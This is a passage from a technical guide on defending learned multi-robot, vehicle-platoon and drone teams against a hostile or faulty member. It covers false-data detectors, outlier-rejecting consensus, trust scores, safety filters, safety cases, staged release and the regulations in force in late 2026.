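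None of these checks would flag a healthy member that reacts to a lie. In one of Gaber and colleagues' runs, a false report made a waiting car start to move. That car truthfully reported its movement, and the car behind it set off too.

### How often detectors are right, and how quickly

Park and Yoo built an onboard monitor that compares each drone's satellite position with the movement predicted from its other sensors. It detected the shared shift in all 20 simulated attack runs at each speed tested, from 2 to 20 cm/s, and raised a false alarm in one of ten clean runs. With so few clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%, by the same 95% bound that applies to collision tests. The monitor also can't determine the drones' true positions.

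In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) trained a detector for misbehaving road vehicles on simulated traffic messages, removing some of the data to mimic poor reception. With a fifth of the data missing, the detector was right 82% of the time about vehicles that reported a fixed position and 92% of the time about vehicles that reported random ones. An adversary could often evade it by hiding small changes in the natural gaps in the data. Learned detectors therefore need adversarial testing of their own.

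A detector that catches most falsified data can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes an earlier platoon detector that caught over 92% of falsified data with fewer than 13% false alarms. If those figures apply to single messages and one message in 1,000 is false, the detector would raise about 140 false alarms for each correct one.

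If errors were independent, waiting for three suspicious messages in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 13% to 0.2%, and the detector would still catch 78% of lies that last three messages. In practice errors cluster, because a dirty sensor or a tall building affects many messages in succession. With a message every 0.1 s, waiting for two more also adds a delay of 0.2 s, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 5 m.

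Whether a detector is fast enough depends on how soon the crash would happen. The car that acted on the stationary attacker's false messages crashed within two seconds. In a platoon simulation in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one car received data that placed the vehicles ahead 80 m too far forward, and hit the car in front after 53 seconds. A detector that needs five seconds could have prevented only the platoon crash.

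Adversaries can also lengthen the detection delay. When Park and Yoo made the false shift start slowly and speed up later, their beacon-based detector took 33.4 seconds to react instead of 5.9. A delivery drone cruising at 20 m/s covers 668 m in that time. Safe gaps and the safety filter have to protect the team until the detector responds.

### Averaging that ignores extremes

Members sometimes need to agree on a number, such as how far along an aisle a fallen box lies. In the simplest method, each member repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbours'. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) explains that one lying member can ruin this by never changing its value, because the others' values eventually converge to it.

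The usual remedy is Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR), which LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues analysed in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). It assumes that at most F members send false values, and each member ignores up to F values above its own and up to F below it.

Suppose a robot puts the box at 11 m, its four neighbours report 10, 11, 12 and 40 m, and F is 1. The robot does the following:

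1. It finds the values above its own, 12 and 40, and drops the larger, 40.
2. It finds the values below its own, which is only 10, and drops it.
3. It averages what remains with its own value: (11 + 11 + 12)/3 ≈ 11.3 m.

A plain average would have given 16.8 m, well beyond the real box. The robot also discarded an honest value, 10, because the false value could have been too low instead of too high. If the liar reports something believable, such as 11.9, the robot may keep it. But LeBlanc and colleagues show that honest members' values never leave the range they started in, so such a lie does limited harm.

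The honest members can agree only if the network has enough links in the right places. Suppose one group of robots puts the box at 10 m and another puts it at 20 m, and each robot has only one neighbour in the other group. With F at 1, every robot drops that neighbour's value as an extreme, so the groups never agree, even if no robot lies.

The exact condition is called (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness. It requires that, for any two separate groups of members, either everyone in one of the groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group, or at least F + 1 members across the two groups do. This is enough if each liar sends the same value to all its neighbours. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) gives a stricter condition for liars that send different values to different neighbours. Of any two separate groups, at least one must contain a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours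 outside that group.

Checking every pair of groups is slow for a large team on the move. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, prove a simpler rule for liars that send everyone the same value. Agreement is certain if every honest member of a team of n always has at least

F + ⌊n/2⌋

neighbours, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. With four robots and one possible liar, that is three neighbours, so every robot has to hear all the others. A shelf that blocks one link is enough to break the rule, although the team may still agree.

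W-MSR is better suited to slowly changing estimates than to warnings. Wardega and colleagues note that at least F + 1 honest members must observe something themselves before the team's shared value changes. If only the east robot sees a person step into the aisle, its neighbours discard its report as an extreme value.

The method also doesn't stop a hostile member from physically blocking or hitting others. The north robot's teammates can ignore its number, but they still have to avoid the 300 kg robot in the middle of the junction. Lee and Panagou assume that hostile robots move like honest ones and never cause collisions. Even perfect agreement among honest members may be unsafe. If one robot proposes passing the box 1 m to the left and another 1 m to the right, the average leads straight into it.

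### Trust scores, and how an honest member can lose its place

A trust score records how well a member has behaved so far. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated a junction without traffic lights where a roadside computer scores each car as

τ = R / (R + P + h).

R is the sum of the checks the car has passed, P is the sum of those it has failed, and h is a constant that keeps new cars' scores low. Older checks gradually count for less. Every car's score starts at zero, and other cars treat the car as trustworthy once its score reaches 0.9.

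Failures count for much more than passes. A pass has a weight of 0.6, while a failure has a weight between 1 and 1,000, depending on the check. If R is 24 and h is 1, a car with no failures scores 0.96. One failure with a weight of 100 lowers that to 0.19.

The cars keep a safe distance from any car with a low trust score and from the cars ahead of it, and their control barrier functions become more conservative. Adding trust scores to the controller reduced average travel time by 17% in one setting, because cars could be less cautious around those with high scores.

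The system must also handle fake cars, which exist only as messages and make real cars wait. The roadside computer watches a suspect for a while and then moves it towards the back of the queue, but a real car goes ahead of it only if its own camera detects nothing where the suspect is supposed to be. Ahmad and colleagues tested what happens when the system wrongly distrusts one honest, real car, using cameras that were right 85% to 95% of the time. This led to a collision in 5% of runs at worst and 0.04% at best. The study assumes that adversaries avoid collisions involving their own vehicles and that nobody attacks the roadside computer.

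An adversary could turn a trust system against an honest member in several ways:

- It can make false accusations, a tactic that *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls bad-mouthing.
- It can feed false satellite positions to an honest member, which then fails the plausibility checks.
- It can cut in front of an honest car so that the car breaks its minimum gap. Ahmad and colleagues reduce the weight of such evidence if the other car has a low score, but an adversary that has behaved well until then would have a high one.

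Wardega and colleagues limit the damage from false accusations by distrusting the accuser too. If robot A accuses robot B, at least one of them must be hostile, provided that honest robots never accuse one another by mistake. Their method pairs each accuser with the robot it accuses and blocks both, so each hostile robot can cause at most one honest robot to be blocked.

A blocked robot keeps moving and forwarding messages, and its teammates ignore only what it claims to have seen. Even so, blocking can deprive the team of important information. In the paper's example with seven simulated robots, two hostile ones cause the team to block four, including the only robot that has seen the target. At the four-way junction, one hostile robot could remove half the team's reports.

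It is harder to decide how heavily to punish a false report. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents, shows that if true and false reports count equally, an agent can tell one truth for every two lies and keep some influence indefinitely. Giving false reports more weight than true ones prevents this. But *Swarm Oracle* (2025) observes that a robot with a dirty sensor often looks exactly like one that lies, and its scheme lets robots regain their reputation. Letting members regain trust seems sensible for machines that share space, as long as the others give a returning member extra room at first.

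### Comparing predicted with observed safety cost

An attack such as MinMax can raise the safety cost while the team reward looks normal. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the team's expected and actual safety costs as a possible defence, though they did not test this. They cite evidence that inconsistent value estimates can reveal attacks on reinforcement learning, but no published study appears to have tried safety-cost monitoring on a team.

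One way to build such a monitor is to keep the safety-cost critic after training and calculate, over K steps,

G = Σₖ γᵏ cₜ₊ₖ + γᴷ V(sₜ₊ₖ₌ᴷ) − V(sₜ),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K − 1, c is the observed cost at each step, and V is the critic's estimate of all future cost. G averages about zero if the critic is accurate and nothing has changed. If the critic expected a future cost of 0.5, the team then incurred 2, and the critic now expects another 1.5, G is 3, ignoring discounting.

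The cost has to count near misses, since a monitor that detects only collisions responds too late. It should also come from separate sensors, such as ceiling cameras. If the robots calculate it from their own falsified positions, the predicted and observed costs can both look normal.

Setting the alarm level is also difficult. Even if G exceeds the level in only 0.1% of normal checks, five independent checks a second would produce a false alarm every 200 seconds on average. This kind of monitor may be more useful for alerting operators to a change than for stopping robots automatically.

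### Responding to a suspect member

The response should start with actions that do little harm if the alarm is false:

1. Widen the gaps around the suspect.
2. Slow down, so that every member needs less room to stop.
3. Stop using the suspect's data.
4. Treat the suspect as a moving obstacle that may do anything physically possible, and track it only with the healthy members' own sensors.
5. Stop, using the fallback manoeuvre prepared for that place.

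If a collision is close, the safety filter should brake at once, whatever stage the response has reached.

Widening the gap comes first because ignoring data can itself be dangerous. Cars in a platoon rely on radio messages to follow closely, so a car that ignores them before dropping back is immediately too close to the car ahead.

If the west robot's messages were always present in training, the other robots' learned policies may respond badly when those messages are missing, because they weren't trained on that input. The developer has to train and test the team with each member's messages missing before an operator can rely on ignoring them. The members also have to start ignoring the messages at the same time. If the north robot ignores the west robot's messages and the east robot still uses them, the two may follow different turn orders.

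Tracking the suspect as an obstacle works only while it is in view. If a robot last saw the suspect three seconds ago, and the suspect can move at up to 2 m/s, the robot has to allow for it being anywhere within 6 m of its last seen position. In a narrow aisle, that soon leaves the robot no safe path, and it should stop.

*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) shows part of this sequence in a simulated platoon with a hand-designed controller. The platoon detected false acceleration data within a few seconds, switched off the affected input and moved the compromised vehicle to the back. Detection restored normal spacing. In a run without the detector, the attacker could change the distance between vehicles, but the controller's collision avoidance still prevented a crash. Moving a suspect to the back requires its cooperation, so this step might work with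 a faulty vehicle but would not with a hostile one.

Ignoring a suspect's data assumes that other sources are sound. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) considers a simulated platoon in which an attacker corrupts every link from the vehicles ahead. Discarding outliers is unreliable in that case, so the method estimates and corrects the false part of each link's data.

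### When stopping is itself dangerous

On a road, the danger in stopping is being hit from behind. A driver at 25 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop. If a bend hides a stationary car until the driver is 60 m away, the driver hits it at about 19 m/s. A car that suspects its teammates should therefore slow gently and leave the traffic lane if it can. In a platoon, the rear vehicles should drop back before those in front brake hard. A car that has already entered a junction should usually clear it before stopping.

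Stopping is safest in a warehouse, but it doesn't stop the hostile robot. If that robot drives at 2 m/s into a stationary one of equal mass, the impact has a quarter of the energy of a head-on collision with both moving at that speed, but the stationary robot can't get out of the way. Stopped robots can also block an escape route or keep staff from reaching a fire. At 2 m/s, a robot that receives the stop command a second later than the robot ahead travels 2 m further, and an adversary may be able to block the command. Each robot therefore needs to stop by itself when it loses contact.

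A drone in flight can't simply stop as a ground robot can. To hover in place, it needs to know its position. If it relies on a satellite signal that drifts at 20 cm/s, it moves 12 m in a minute while its instruments show it holding still. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. Landing immediately can bring a drone down on people, and automatic landings were part of the failure at Vivid Sydney. A safer plan would give each drone its own holding height and landing area, and a way to reach them without satellite positions.

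### Halting a fleet with false alarms

If any alarm stops the whole team, an adversary can stop the team just by looking suspicious. In Ahmad and colleagues' simulation, six fake cars in three of the eight lanes held up traffic within a minute. The researchers' response brought travel times almost back to normal without stopping the real cars.

Ordinary errors cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots and each sets off one false alarm per 1,000 hours. If every alarm stops the whole floor, all work halts about every five hours. If an alarm stops only the four robots at one junction, each robot stops about once every 250 hours.

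Raising the alarm threshold would reduce these stoppages, but *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* warns that a vehicle safety system must not suppress genuine alerts. Matching the response to the evidence is better. One unconfirmed hazard message can justify slowing down, but a full stop can wait for a second source unless a member's own sensors show that a collision is close. Confirmation must arrive while the member still has room to stop.

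The team also needs a rule for restarting. An adversary can repeat the alarm if robots restart automatically after a minute, but waiting for a person makes each stop longer. A tester can measure this weakness by training an adversary that earns reward for every minute the team stands still, then recording how much work the team loses and whether any members collide while stopping.

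## Deciding whether the team may be fielded

After testing a team and adding defences, an operator still has to decide whether to field it. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can check them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to new United Nations rules, defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market.

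Vehicle regulators have begun to rely on safety cases. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which centres on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A companion text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts depend more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

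A persuasive document could therefore help a weak system get approved, so it matters a lot who checks the evidence. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need audited safety management and that their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria.

### A safety case for the warehouse

Suppose the operator of the warehouse robots claims that no healthy robot will have a preventable collision, even if an adversary controls one robot and can falsify every radio message. The claim applies to a fenced floor with nobody inside, at speeds up to 2 m/s.

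The claim doesn't cover cases with two hostile robots or false laser readings. The operator has to explain why those cases are unlikely or extend the tests to include them. The claim also doesn't cover a hostile robot ramming a stationary one, because no controller could prevent that.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is within reach of a moving robot | Tests showing that opening any gate stops every robot | An override key, or a gate sensor that reports over the robots' own network |
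| Every motor command passes through the safety filter | Wiring and software diagrams, and failed attempts to reach the motors another way | A maintenance port that bypasses the filter |
| The filter brakes in time for anything the robot's own laser detects | Measured delay and braking with a full load and worn tyres; a proof for that braking model | A filter that takes positions from the same radio link as the policy; a shelf that blocks the laser |
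| The team withstands trained adversaries | Fresh runs with new adversaries and no preventable collision | A later adversary that causes one; a simulator that makes braking distances too short |
| A robot that loses contact stops safely by itself | Trials that cut the link at full speed | A fallback manoeuvre that waits for a central command |
| The remaining collisions injure nobody | Impact energies and a battery-fire plan | A fire that reaches an area where people work |

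A false position sent over the shared radio link can both cause the policy to propose a dangerous action and hide the danger from the filter, so multiplying their failure rates can understate the risk. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in 1 of 100 attacks, and the filter misses 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If the two fail independently, 1 attack in 100,000 gets past both. If only 1% of the dangerous proposals come from false positions that also hide the danger from the filter, about 11 attacks in 100,000 get through. If all of them do, 1 attack in 100 gets through, the same as with no filter.

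If a step is defeated, the operator may still be able to release the team by narrowing the claim. For example, if a shelf blocks the laser at one junction, the claim might still hold there at 1 m/s.

### The release checklist

The safety case gives the reasons the team should be safe. The person signing the release can use a checklist to confirm that the necessary parts exist and work.

| Item | Evidence to ask for | Not enough |
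|---|---|---|
| Bounded authority for the policy | A trial in which a deliberately faulty policy requests too much speed or a forbidden area, and the motor controller refuses | A penalty for speeding in the training reward |
| Independent collision layer | A trial with every radio message false, and a diagram of the layer's own sensors and computer | Good results with accurate data |
| Adversarial test record | An attack budget dated before the tests, and collision counts for new adversaries | A small fall in team reward, or success against the adversary used in training |
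| Tested fallback manoeuvre | Hardware trials at full speed and load, with all members stopping at once | A simulation, or a trial with one robot |
| Controlled software updates | Signed software, a record of each robot's version, and a rehearsed return to the last tested version | A supplier's assurance that it tests its updates |
| Event logging | A successful reconstruction of a staged near miss from the logs alone | Logs that exist only on the robots |
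| A named person who can stop the team | A name for every shift, and a timed drill that ends when the last robot stops | A shared telephone number |

Updates are riskier for a learned team than for most software because two training runs can settle on opposite turn orders. If the north robot has the new policy and the east robot still has the old one, each may expect the other to wait, and they can collide without an adversary. Operators often install an update on a few machines first to limit the effect of a fault, but in a learned team this creates that mix of policies. The operator should instead try a new policy on a separate, complete team, then update all the working robots while they are stationary.

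For each decision, a useful log records what the robot observed, what the policy proposed, what the filter allowed and which software version was running. It also includes positions from an independent source, such as ceiling cameras, because a robot with false positions will log them as true. Access to the logs should be limited, since an adversary could use them to build imitations of the team's policies.

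The named person can't prevent most first collisions, because a hostile robot moving at 2 m/s travels 10 m if they take five seconds to notice it and press the button. A quick stop can still prevent the next collision. The drill should use the real control screen and the whole team, because testing the button alone wouldn't reveal a mistake like the one at the Melbourne drone show, where the first hold command reached no drones.

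### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a directive from 2006 remains in force. The regulation covers warehouse robots but generally excludes road vehicles, aircraft, military machines and research machines used temporarily in laboratories. An operator that builds robots for its own use counts as their manufacturer.

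Several of its requirements suit a robot team:

- Machines that work together towards the same end can count as a single machine, and the risk assessment must include their interactions.
- Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the risks call for it.
- Losing the communication link must not create a hazard. If a linked machine would be dangerous when left running, the stop control must be able to stop it too.
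- Mobile machines that drive themselves must carry out their safety functions without relying on the remote supervisor. They must also work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both.
- The machine must keep evidence of changes to its software. The record of safety software versions has to remain available for five years after each upload.

The regulation's wording on malicious attempts is broad enough to include an outsider who takes over one robot and drives it at the others, but it doesn't mention that case or prescribe a test for it. A manufacturer that relies only on an enclosed zone may protect people without preventing the robots from hitting one another.

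The regulation has a separate approval procedure for machine-learning components that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a frozen policy counts. A manufacturer can largely avoid the question by having a hand-written filter perform the safety function.

The EU's AI Act also sets duties for high-risk systems that address risks including attacks by third parties, but none of these duties bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

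The amendment also took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the protection's effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

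For road vehicles, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approval. Manufacturers must assess risks, test their protections, detect attacks and keep data for investigating them. The threats it lists include false messages for coordinating manoeuvres, fake vehicles and blocked communication. Its main remedy for false messages is to check their authenticity and integrity, which doesn't detect false information from a genuine sender.

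The list contains no attacks made through a vehicle's movements. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so it does not cover a hostile driver who brakes in front of a platoon. If an intruder takes over a platoon member, the regulation covers the break-in but does not require a test of how the other vehicles respond.

ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023). It requires that the brakes act if the truck loses power or control of its speed or steering, and that they can stop the truck within the range at which it detects people (ANSI, *ISO 3691-4:2023*). These rules cover faults and people in the way, not adversaries, although a truck that stops for a person may also stop for a hostile robot that its sensors detect. ISO has listed the standard for revision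 since December 2023.

In the United States, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine and set requirements for separation, operator authorisation and cybersecurity, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

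Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version of the rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. Right of way would then depend partly on broadcasts, so an assessor should ask how a team responds to a false broadcast. Ryan adds that a US government audit found gaps in the planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

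| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Faults | Intrusions and false data | Hostile member's movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered by general wording, with no specific test |
| AI Act high-risk duties | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Robustness and accuracy | Covered | Not named; machinery requirements still to come |
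| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Not its subject | Covered | Not covered, apart from the break-in |
| ISO 3691-4 | Published, due for revision | Covered | Not mentioned in the summaries above | Not mentioned in the summaries above |
| US drone rules | Waivers now; Part 108 not final | Depends on the waiver | Cybersecurity in the proposal | Not mentioned in the summaries above |

A team could therefore meet every rule that applies to it without being tested against a hostile member. An assessor who wants that test will usually have to ask for it in the contract or the safety case.

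### Releasing the team in stages

Staged release limits the harm from anything the tests missed. Each stage relaxes one limit, so if something goes wrong, the operator knows which change to suspect first. Nobody enters the fenced area at any stage, and letting staff work among the robots would need a new safety case. The figures below are illustrative.

| Stage | Area | Top speed | Stopping distance | Smallest gap at crossings |
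|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One isolated junction, four robots | 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m | 6 m |
| 2 | Same junction | 1 m/s | 1 m | 6 m |
| 3 | Same junction | 2 m/s | 3 m | 6 m |
| 4 | Same junction | 2 m/s | 3 m | 3.2 m |
| 5 | Whole floor | 2 m/s | 3 m | 3.2 m |

The last gap is the stopping distance plus 0.1 m of position error for each robot. The motor controller should enforce the speed limit, because a faulty or tampered policy could ignore a limit that exists only in the policy.

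Slowing a learned team down can cause a collision if the robots learned their timing at a higher speed. Suppose the south robot has learned to wait 5 seconds while the north and east robots cross, each taking 2 seconds at 2 m/s. At 0.5 m/s each takes 8 seconds, so the south robot sets off while the north robot is still crossing. The developer should include every stage's speed in training and test each one in simulation before any robot moves.

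Before each stage, the operator should repeat the adversarial tests at the new speed and gap, and require a minimum record of ordinary work. By the formula for runs without a collision, the operator needs about 30,000 crossings without a loss of separation to show with 95% confidence that the rate of loss is below 1 in 10,000. That takes 150 hours at 200 crossings an hour. This record shows how the team performs in normal work, but it is weak evidence of how the team would perform under attack, because it includes no attacks.

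The operator should also write down in advance what will send the team back:

- After any contact between robots, or any failure of the fallback manoeuvre, the team stops and returns to stage 1.
- If a robot loses separation, or the filter intervenes more often than it did in testing, the team goes back one stage.
- If a robot has a gap in its logs or runs an unknown software version, it stops until someone finds the cause.

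The named person should be able to apply these rules without a manager's permission. After a step back, the count of clean crossings starts again from zero.

### When to test again

Any change to the policy's parameters requires a full retest with new adversaries, because even training meant to make a policy safer can make it worse, as the ARC study showed. A change to the filter, sensors or radio also requires a retest, because the earlier results apply only to the combination tested.

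A change to the map can make the team less safe even when the software stays the same. Suppose a hostile robot drives straight at a healthy one, both at 2 m/s. The healthy robot needs 2.5 seconds to stop, during which the two together cover 8 m. If its laser detects obstacles 8 m ahead, it has stopped by the time the hostile robot hits it, and the impact releases 300 J. If a new shelf cuts that range to 5 m, the healthy robot is still moving at about 1.2 m/s on impact, which releases 750 J. The affected area also needs retesting when there are new junctions, floor surfaces or radio dead spots.

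Team size matters mainly because it affects how many members can meet in one place. Four robots at a junction form 6 pairs, and eight form 28. In simulation, team members running Gadipudi and colleagues' policy began to collide once the team was much larger than the one used in training. The operator should test the largest group that could meet in one place, and retest if that group could get larger. A team that loses a member also needs a test if its policy relies on that member's messages.

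Replacing a worn robot with an identical one needs only a check of its brakes, sensors and software version.

The legal triggers are narrower. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changing the safety control system. A retrained policy that collides more often might need no such measure and so fall outside the definition. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority of any change that affects a vehicle's cybersecurity. Its companion, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

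A team also needs retesting even when nothing about it has changed, because attack methods improve. In the drone swarm study, an improved search tool exposed weaknesses that the first tool had missed. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to confirm at least once a year that their protections still work. Yearly retesting would be a sensible minimum for a robot team too.

### Whether a learned policy should have the last word

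The checklist assumes that a verified layer, such as a safety filter, has final control over the actions the policy proposes. Some developers want to omit that layer. Gadipudi and colleagues, for example, train with a filter and remove it before deployment.

The main argument for a verified layer is that tests cover only the adversaries someone has tried, while a valid filter checks every action, including those in situations nobody foresaw. Its proof still holds after the policy is retrained, and the filter can limit the harm from a backdoor in the policy. An assessor can measure a braking distance and check a short proof, but can't inspect a large neural network in the same way.

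Critics can reply that "verified" means only that the layer is safe if its assumptions hold. A false position or a neighbour that does not brake can defeat a cooperative filter. The layer may still depend on learning, for instance if it uses a neural network to recognise people in camera images. It can also cause deadlocks and may run slowly for a large team.

The layer's simple fallback can also be the wrong choice. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of three-vehicle emergencies, there were more collisions when every vehicle braked fully than when the vehicles used a method that included a learned braking policy.

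Much of the disagreement is about whether the team always has a simple, safe action available. Warehouse robots usually have one, but a car halfway across a junction or a drone that has lost track of its position may not.

The law leaves the choice open. The UN rules for driverless vehicles set a safety objective but don't prescribe how to engineer the system, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The Machinery Regulation allows learned components to perform safety functions if they go through the separate approval procedure.

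For a warehouse team, the verified layer should always be able to override the learned policy, because braking is nearly always safe there and an unnecessary stop mostly just causes delay. Platoons and drones need a layer with several verified fallbacks, such as slowing, changing lane or flying to a reserved landing area. A learned policy could choose among these fallbacks but not add new ones.

The case for giving a learned policy the final decision is strongest when the layer finds no safe action, because a policy trained to reduce harm may then do better than automatic full braking. But an adversary could try to trigger that handover by feeding the layer false data, so the developer would have to test the handover against an adversary rewarded for causing it.
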